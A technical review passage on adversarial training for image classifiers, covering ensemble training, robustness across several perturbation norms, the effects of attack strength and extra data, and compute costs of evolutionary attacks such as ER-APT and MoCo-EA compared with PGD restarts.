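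Ensemble adversarial training takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, designed it to fix a failure of training on single-step attacks. They studied an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet against an attack that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The attack made this adversarially trained network misclassify 26.6% of images, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary Inception-v3.

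Most of the apparent improvement disappeared when a small random step was added before the gradient step, within the same budget. The error on the trained network jumped to 64.8%. Training had made the loss curve sharply around each image, so the gradient there no longer pointed towards harmful perturbations. The random step moved the attack out of that region.

Ensemble training makes this escape harder. For each batch, it randomly picks either the current network or one of several fixed networks trained earlier, and uses that network's gradient to perturb half of the images. The current network can distort its own gradients but not those of the fixed networks.

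Tramèr and colleagues tested the result with attacks transferred from networks not used in training. The table shows error rates for Inception-v3 at a budget of 16/256, so lower is better.

| Training | Clean images | One step on its own gradient | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
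| Ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

Training on adversarial examples from two fixed networks cut the error under transferred attacks by 6.8 points. Adding a third network made the examples more varied but cut the error by only another 0.6 points. It also made the trained model much weaker against attacks on its own gradient, which now supplied a quarter of the adversarial examples instead of a third. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that diversity brings "some marginal improvement" and that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the model being trained. ER-APT and EvoUAD-AT attack the current model, so they lack this separation.

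The claim of robustness applies only to transferred examples. White-box attacks with several steps or a random first step fooled the ensemble-trained networks about as often as the single-step-trained network. An ensemble-trained network won the first round of a 2017 competition, with 95.3% accuracy against attackers who could not see it. The network was then released, so attackers could target it directly. In the final round, the defence with the best worst-case result randomly altered each image before passing it to this network, and its accuracy fell to 53.6% under the strongest attack.

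Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can query a network and see its confidence in its answers could estimate the gradient and then use the random-step attack. GenAttack and GenGradAttack, which use the same kind of query, usually succeeded against an adversarially trained Inception-v3.

### Several norms at once

A perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used CIFAR-10 budgets of 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 2000/255, or about 7.8, in $\ell_1$. An attack that changes all 3,072 colour values by 4/255 has an $\ell_1$ size of 48, about six times the $\ell_1$ budget. An $\ell_1$ attack can instead change seven values from 0 to 1, which exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ budget. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so even a perfect search of one would miss most of the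 other.

Tramèr and Boneh attack each training image in every norm, then train either on the strongest resulting example or on all of them equally. The table's middle column gives accuracy when the attacker can choose the more harmful norm for each image, and the last column gives the average accuracy across the two norms.

| Training | Attacker chooses the norm | Average of the two norms |
|---|---|---|
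| $\ell_\infty$ only | 16.4% | 44.9% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 53.1% | 60.0% |
| Both, all examples | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Both, strongest example | 61.1% | 64.1% |
| Limit without a trade-off | 66.2% | 68.6% |

The last row shows the best accuracy one model could reach if resisting one norm did not make it worse at resisting the other. Training on the strongest example raised accuracy under the attacker's choice by 45 points over $\ell_\infty$ training, but it lowered accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The model trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had 71.0% accuracy under them, and the table implies that the combined model had between about 61% and 67%, a loss of roughly 4 to 10 points.

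Training on the strongest example also beat training on all of them by 1.7 points against an attacker who chooses the norm, even though training on all of them gives the model more variety at each step. One would expect this result from the argument for minimizing the highest loss.

#### Why robustness in one norm can cost robustness in another

The trade-off can arise in a simple classification task where the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature nearly always equals the label, and 10,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. When the label is +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

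An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.04 can lower every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the mean of their sum from 200 to −200, but it barely changes the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attack with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can change the sum by only 2. A model that relies on the strong feature therefore withstands the $\ell_\infty$ attack and fails under the $\ell_1$ attack, while a model that relies on the weak features does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh prove that on data like this, no classifier averages better than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, which is the accuracy of always giving the same answer.

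Their CIFAR-10 results show a much milder trade-off. But no search method, evolutionary or otherwise, could remove a trade-off that comes from the data.

#### Where gradients fail during training

On MNIST, a separate problem with zero gradients made the trade-off worse. Most pixels in a digit image are black. Networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.3 learned filters that output zero until a pixel's brightness passes 0.3, so such an attack cannot activate them at a black pixel. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack can brighten a few pixels past this threshold, but the gradient is zero below it and so does not lead PGD to brighten them.

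A network trained on all three norms also masked its gradients. It seemed to resist $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks that followed gradients, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks, despite the extra computation. Evolutionary search has a better chance of helping here than in the other experiments, because restarts of PGD would keep reaching the same flat region. ER-APT and EvoUAD-AT do not test this, since both use a single $\ell_\infty$ budget and begin with gradient steps.

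#### Mixed attacks and later methods

An attacker can also divide the budget between two kinds of change. A CIFAR-10 model trained on both $\ell_\infty$ noise and small rotations and shifts had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one kind, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine them. Combining $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for a linear classifier, splitting the budget between two norms is no stronger than choosing the better one for each image.

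*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* criticizes simple combinations of attacks because they give poor and unpredictable protection against the worst norm. Its training method balances the norms better and gets significantly better worst-case results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes an approach that needs less computation because it does not run every attack at once. It relies on the conjecture that training has to cover all the perturbation types over its whole course, but not at every step. The good results of the one-sample generator in Adversarial Distributional Training are consistent with this conjecture.

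### A stronger search for a single example

Searching from many points can also help training by finding one stronger example. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) tested how much a stronger search helps by training a WRN-28-10 network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps, adjusting the step size to match. They measured robust accuracy with two versions of APGD and a multi-targeted attack.

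| PGD steps in training | CIFAR-10 images only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 51.31% | 58.87% |

The second step adds 14 points without the extra images, but going from ten steps to sixteen adds only half a point. Ten repeated training runs at ten steps averaged 50.80% with a spread of 0.23 points, so the gain from sixteen steps is about twice that spread. The generators in Adversarial Distributional Training gained 0.2 and 0.4 points over the well-tuned PGD baseline, which could easily be due to chance.

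ER-APT and its baseline, FAP, both use two attack steps, and a stronger search can help more with two steps than with ten. Part of ER-APT's gain could therefore come from finding stronger examples, unless two steps already get close to the maximum loss within the small perturbation budget.

Gowal and colleagues also changed the loss that the attack maximizes during training. The next table compares three choices of this loss. They used ordinary cross-entropy to update the network in every case. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for the attacked image are from those for the clean image.

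| Loss used by the attack | Accuracy under 40-step PGD | Accuracy under the stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| KL divergence | 50.67% | 48.53% |
| Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% |

Training on the margin loss gives the highest accuracy against PGD, but the stronger attacks lower that accuracy by 5.9 points, compared with 3.1 for cross-entropy. This suggests that the network trained on the margin loss learned to mislead PGD. Attackers like the margin loss because it often finds mistakes faster, but a better attack does not necessarily make a better training method. A hybrid that switched to a new loss would therefore need its own training experiment, with a final test against strong attacks.

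For TRADES, the better attack loss depended on the training data, though the differences were under one percentage point. Replacing KL divergence with cross-entropy in the attack raised robust accuracy from 51.91% to 52.76% with CIFAR-10 alone, but lowered it from 59.45% to 58.98% with the extra images.

### More images and larger networks

The same study tested several changes unrelated to finding better perturbations. Each row below shows a change to the same baseline, the WRN-28-10 network with ten PGD steps and 50.80% robust accuracy.

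| Change | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 PGD steps instead of 10 | 0.5 points |
| Training budget of 9.6/255 instead of 8/255 | 1.0 points |
| Averaging the network's weights over training | 1.5 points |
| Larger network, WRN-46-20 | 2.4 points |
| 500,000 extra images | 7.6 points |

The extra images came from a large collection of web photographs, and an ordinary classifier labeled them. Gowal and colleagues also used larger batches and trained for longer when they added these images. Neither change explains the gain, because each one slightly lowered robust accuracy when they trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

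The gain from half a million new images was about three times that of Adversarial Distributional Training in its most favourable comparison on CIFAR-10, and nearly five times the gain over TRADES from either ten random starts or evolved features. These gains were measured on different networks and against different attacks, but they differ by too much for that to change their order.

AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix, which alter existing training images in many ways, all lowered robust accuracy, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. Gowal and colleagues used the methods' default settings and suspect that more tuning would improve the results. They also tested adding different numbers of photographs from a second collection. Going from 200,000 extra images to 500,000 raised robust accuracy from 57.29% to 59.12%, but a million gave 58.89%. They had ranked the photographs by how confidently a classifier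 assigned them to CIFAR-10's classes, so the later ones were probably less relevant.

Overfitting may explain why new images help so much more than new perturbations. On CIFAR-10 alone, training for 400 epochs instead of 200 lowered robust accuracy from 50.80% to 50.16%. Tramèr and Boneh report that their multi-norm CIFAR-10 models reached 100% accuracy on the training data but only about 60% under attack on test images. Once a network withstands the attacks on its training images, it learns little from another perturbation of the same images, but a new image can still expose a mistake.

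Gowal and colleagues then combined the most useful changes, including TRADES, weight averaging and a network with 267 million weights. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.20% without extra images and 65.88% with them, up from previous bests of 53.74% and 59.53%.

Later record-setting models used far more data. RobustBench is a public ranking of defended models that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a RobustBench table from about 2024, with scores that fit CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The top two models in that table had robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69%. Both used very large networks and 50 million synthetic training images, a hundred times as many extra images as Gowal and colleagues used in 2020. The top model's paper is about network design, and the second model's paper is about better image generators. Newer models may have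 overtaken both.

A hybrid attack could still improve such a model, because training can combine more images with better perturbations. The closest test so far is EvoUAD-AT with a million synthetic images, where the gain was 0.7 points.

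## The cost of the extra search

When restarts and evolution bring similar gains, as they did in the EvoUAD-AT experiments, the choice between them depends on how much computation each needs. A hybrid attack evaluates many perturbations of each image, and adversarial training repeats this every time it revisits the image. Most of the extra computation comes from maintaining a population of perturbations, which restarts also require, and evolving that population usually adds much less.

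### Counting passes through the network

The counts below use one forward pass as the unit and treat a backward pass as two, so computing a gradient takes three units. This 2:1 ratio of backward to forward compute is a convention. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, puts the ratio at 2:1 for most layers, but at 1:1 for a network's first layer and up to 3:1 for some networks trained in small batches. Its measurements also made 2:1 look very likely, at least for its own setup.

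The convention of counting a backward pass as two forward passes fits training better than attacks. In training, the backward pass computes a gradient for each layer's weights and another for its input, and each takes about as much computation as a forward pass. An attack on an image doesn't need the weight gradients, so code that skips them can reduce the backward pass to about the computation of one forward pass.

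### ER-APT's attack

Suppose a population has $N$ members and the attack runs for $T$ iterations. ER-APT computes one gradient per member in each iteration, which takes $3NT$ units. It then ranks the members by their loss after the gradient step, and computing those losses takes up to $NT$ more units. Mutation and crossover only do arithmetic on pixel values, so they need no passes. Jia and colleagues use $N = 9$ and $T = 2$.

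| Attack | Formula | Units per image |
|---|---|---|
| One PGD run | $3T$ | 6 |
| Nine restarts | $3NT$ | 54 |
| Nine restarts, keeping the best three | $3NT + N$ | 63 |
| ER-APT | up to $4NT$ | 72 |

ER-APT's attack therefore takes 12 times as much computation as one PGD run. Of the 66 extra units, 48 are for computing the gradients of eight more perturbations and 18 are for fitness checks. Restarts that keep only their best endpoints also need nine of those checks, so evolving the population adds only nine units beyond what those restarts use.

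The total is an upper limit because the three survivors of the first iteration enter the second unchanged. An implementation that kept the intermediate values from their fitness checks could reuse them for the next gradient and save three units. With a 1:1 ratio, ER-APT would take 54 units and PGD 4, so the attack would take 13.5 times as much compute as PGD instead of 12 times.

### Updating the model

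Training on several examples per image also makes each update take more compute. FAP, the baseline that trains on one PGD perturbation, processes a clean image and an adversarial one, at three units of compute each. ER-APT processes a clean image and three adversarial ones. Including the attack, FAP uses 12 units per image and ER-APT uses 84, seven times as many.

The measured difference in training time is much smaller. Jia and colleagues report these times for training with 16 images per class:

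| Dataset | FAP | ER-APT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 25 minutes | 42 minutes | 1.68 |
| DTD (textures) | 21 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.43 |
| OxfordPets | 19 minutes | 27 minutes | 1.42 |
| UCF101 | 35 minutes | 55 minutes | 1.57 |

One explanation is that image passes take up only a small part of FAP's training time. On Caltech101, 72 extra units per image added 17 minutes. At that rate, FAP's own 12 units would take about three minutes, and the remaining 22 minutes would go to work that does not grow with the population, such as loading photographs and processing the class descriptions. By the same estimate, image passes take 7% to 11% of FAP's time across all four datasets. Another explanation is that the graphics processor (an NVIDIA A100) had spare capacity and handled the nine perturbations in parallel.

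Either way, the compute required is no reason to have left out the nine-restart control. Running nine restarts, keeping the best three endpoints and training on them would take 75 units instead of ER-APT's 84, or about 40 minutes instead of 42 on Caltech101 by the same estimate.

### One generation of MoCo-EA

MoCo-EA is an exception to the rule that evolution is cheap, because most of its gradient steps are part of crossover. Kim and colleagues give the cost of one generation as

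$$\left(N + \left\lfloor \tfrac{N}{2} \right\rfloor (\tau s + k)\right) C_{\text{fw}} + \left\lfloor \tfrac{N}{2} \right\rfloor \tau s\, C_{\text{bw}}$$

where $C_{\text{fw}}$ and $C_{\text{bw}}$ are the costs of a forward and a backward pass, $\tau$ is the number of gradient steps on each pair's control point, $s$ is the number of curve points used at each step, and $k$ is the number of candidates evaluated for the pair's two children. With the default settings ($N = 30$, $\tau = 5$, $s = 3$, $k = 6$), this comes to $30 + 15 \times 21 = 345$ forward passes and $15 \times 15 = 225$ backward passes. PGD with 40 steps takes about 40 of each. In units, that is 795 against 120, so one generation costs as much as 6.6 PGD runs. With a 1:1 ratio it would be 7.1.

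Kim and colleagues report that MoCo-EA needs 94% to 99% fewer forward evaluations than their gradient-free evolutionary attack. This reduction is not relative to PGD. The next table shows their result for CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, with backward passes and total units calculated from the formula.

| Average per image | Gradient-free evolution | MoCo-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Generations, successful attacks only | 367.9 | 1.7 |
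| Forward passes | 12,329 | 628 |
| Backward passes | 0 | about 390 |
| Total units | 12,329 | about 1,408 |
| Running time | 29.44 seconds | 6.08 seconds |

Counting the backward passes reduces the saving from 95% to 89%, and the saving in running time is 79%. MoCo-EA's 1,408 units are also enough for almost 12 PGD runs of 40 steps. The network in this test had only ordinary training, so one such run would probably fool it on nearly every image.

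Failed attacks inflate some of the savings in forward passes. The baseline stops after 1,000 generations, or 30,000 forward passes. Under the $\ell_2$ budget it failed on 28 of 30 images, and those failures account for 28,000 of the 28,052 passes it averaged per image. The 98% saving reported for that budget therefore depends almost entirely on the generation limit Kim and colleagues chose.

The limit on generations matters even more on an adversarially trained network, where most images resist every attack. Kim and colleagues do not say how much computation they allowed in the test where MoCo-EA succeeded on about 17 more images than AutoAttack. A limit of ten generations would allow as much computation on each resisting image as 66 PGD runs. A limit of 1,000 would take about an hour per image even at the speed of the smaller CIFAR-10 network, and more than 5,000 images resisted, so the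 limit was presumably much lower. Without this figure, readers cannot tell whether PGD would have succeeded on as many images with the same amount of computation.

### Evaluating features instead of images

EvoUAD-AT keeps its search cheap by evolving features. Its eight candidates per image enter the network after the second block, so only the later layers have to process them. In ResNet-18, those layers do about 48% of the computation, and eight candidates cost

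$$8 \times 0.48 \approx 3.9 \text{ units}$$

instead of the eight units for passing eight new images through the whole network.

The larger saving comes from not running PGD for each candidate. A ten-step PGD run takes 30 units, so making eight separate adversarial images would take 240. The two candidates chosen for training also share the early layers, so the update takes less compute than training on two separate images.

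Dong, Yu and colleagues measured how long training took with evolved features and with several random starts:

| Source of variety | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|
| One PGD example | 2.58 |
| 3 random starts | 6.93 |
| 5 random starts | 11.30 |
| 10 random starts | 21.99 |
| 15 random starts | 32.78 |
| Evolved features | 3.20 |

Over 100 epochs, training with evolved features would take a little over five hours and training with ten random starts almost 37 hours, with nearly the same robust accuracy. Training time rises almost exactly linearly with the number of random starts, by about 2.15 minutes per epoch for each start. At that rate, evolved features take as long as about 1.25 random starts. Even three starts took more than twice as long as evolved features and gave lower robust accuracy.

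The extra training time for the full method is less certain. The method took 3.97 minutes per epoch, 21% more than the 3.28 minutes for TRADES. But the baseline that took 2.58 minutes in the table above has exactly the same accuracies as TRADES, so it is presumably the same model. Compared with that baseline, the increase is 54%. Dong, Yu and colleagues do not explain why the two times differ.

Their times for single-step training are also hard to reconcile with the pass counts. Adding the method to RS-FGSM raised the time per epoch by 13%, from 32.4 to 36.7 seconds. An attack with one gradient takes three units and the update takes another three to six, so eight candidate evaluations should raise the time by at least 40%. They may have used a different configuration in this test or left some of the work out of the timing.

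### Memory

Nine perturbations of a 224 by 224 photograph take up only about 5.4 megabytes at four bytes per value. The network's intermediate values need far more memory, because the backward pass uses each layer's output from the forward pass. Computing gradients for nine perturbations at once takes about nine times as much of this memory as computing them for one. An attack can avoid the increase by processing the perturbations one after another, but it then loses the time saved by parallel processing. Fitness checks need no backward pass, so the network can discard each layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it.

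EvoUAD-AT carries 769 numbers per image between epochs. At two bytes per number, these take about 77 megabytes for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, while storing one full perturbation per image would take about 307 megabytes. The difference grows with image size. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, storing 769 numbers per image would take about two gigabytes, while storing full perturbations would take about 385 gigabytes.

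### Ways to make the search cheaper

Parallel evaluation can shorten the running time without reducing the number of passes. MoCo-EA's default settings produce 75 backward calls per generation, each covering three points on one curve. This suggests that the code processes the 15 pairs of parents one at a time. It could instead optimize all the curves together in five calls, each covering 45 points.

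The running times suggest that this would help. On ImageNet, MoCo-EA took 5.05 seconds for about 825 units, or 6.1 milliseconds per unit, compared with 4.3 milliseconds on CIFAR-10. Yet one pass through the ImageNet network takes roughly 30 times as much computation as one through the CIFAR-10 network. If Kim and colleagues used the same hardware for both, the processor must have been idle much of the time on CIFAR-10.

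Restarts, however, are even easier to run in parallel than an evolutionary attack, because they never have to exchange information, while an evolutionary attack must wait for every fitness score before it can select parents. When a large batch of images already uses the processor's full capacity, neither method gains much from running in parallel. This may be why the time for random starts rose so steadily in Dong, Yu and colleagues' experiment.

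A smaller population saves computation. Halving MoCo-EA's population to 15 cut its time per CIFAR-10 image from 6.08 seconds to 2.96 without lowering its success rate. Kim and colleagues conclude that small populations are the most efficient, but they tested this only on an ordinarily trained network. ER-APT's attack takes 48 units of computation with six members, 72 with nine and 120 with 15. Populations above nine did not clearly improve robust accuracy, so going from nine members to 15 added 48 units for little benefit.

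Because EvoUAD-AT continues each image's search from one epoch to the next, it can run a single generation per visit, which takes 3.9 units. Ten generations per visit would take 39 units, more than the PGD attack itself. Running only one works if the network changes slowly enough for the old search direction to remain useful.

ER-APT could in principle save its survivors between visits too. But training methods often crop or flip an image differently each time, so a stored perturbation would no longer line up with the image. Channel means and standard deviations are less sensitive to these changes because they do not record where a pattern appears.

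### A comparison at matched compute

Separating the effect of evolution from that of restarts requires a comparison at equal compute, which researchers already use for gradient attacks. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, estimates the attack's compute as two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, multiplied by the numbers of iterations and restarts. *AttackBench* (2024), a framework for comparing gradient attacks, caps the number of forward and backward passes for every attack, because unequal numbers can unfairly favour one attack.

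Comparing runs with the same total number of iterations can also show where an attack's variety comes from. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) compared five restarts of 100 iterations with one run of 500 and found almost the same success rates. This suggests that the attack's variety comes from its update direction rather than its starting points.

The following versions of ER-APT would use nearly the same amount of computation per image. Each would supply three perturbations for training, so updating the model would also take equal computation.

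| Attack | Units | What the comparison with ER-APT would isolate |
|---|---|---|
| ER-APT, nine members and two iterations | 72 | |
| Ten PGD restarts of two steps, keeping the best three | 70 | Evolution as a whole |
| Three PGD runs of eight steps, keeping all three | 72 | Many short searches instead of a few long ones |
| ER-APT with new random starts instead of mutants and crossover children | 72 | Mutation and crossover |
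| Ten members with parents drawn at random, keeping the best three at the end | 70 | Selection of parents |

All versions should use the same loss function and the same weights on the clean and adversarial parts of training. Each needs its own step size, since a step as large as the whole perturbation budget may suit an attack with two steps but not one with eight. Each version should be trained several times, because ER-APT's results on a single dataset seem to vary by about a point, and every trained model should be tested against the same strong attack, such as AutoAttack.

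A comparison of the attacks alone could give PGD the same budget as MoCo-EA. The budget for one generation would cover six PGD restarts of 40 steps, with 75 units left over. Both attacks should stop as soon as they succeed, and the experimenter should record which images only one of them breaks. It would also help to test several budgets, because a single one could give a misleading ranking. *PDPGD* (2021) compared a new gradient attack with PGD at equal numbers of gradient queries and found that the new attack always won "given a sufficient computational budget".

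The restarts should also be as efficient as possible. PGD with a fixed step size can return to a point it has already visited, after which it repeats the same moves. In the first two-pixel example, PGD stops moving after four steps, so a run of 100 steps would waste 96. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes detecting such cycles and immediately moving to a new random start, which makes restarts stronger for the same number of iterations. Its experiments use a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget, as Kim and colleagues did for their PGD endpoints.

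Neither Jia and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues compared their method with restarts using the same amount of computation. Dong, Yu and colleagues came closest, by comparing the running time of evolving features with that of using various numbers of random starts. But they did not equalize the computation, and the two methods differ in whether they vary features or images as well as in whether they use evolution. A comparison between evolved features and AUM, which changes features at random, is missing and would need almost no adjustment for differences in computation.
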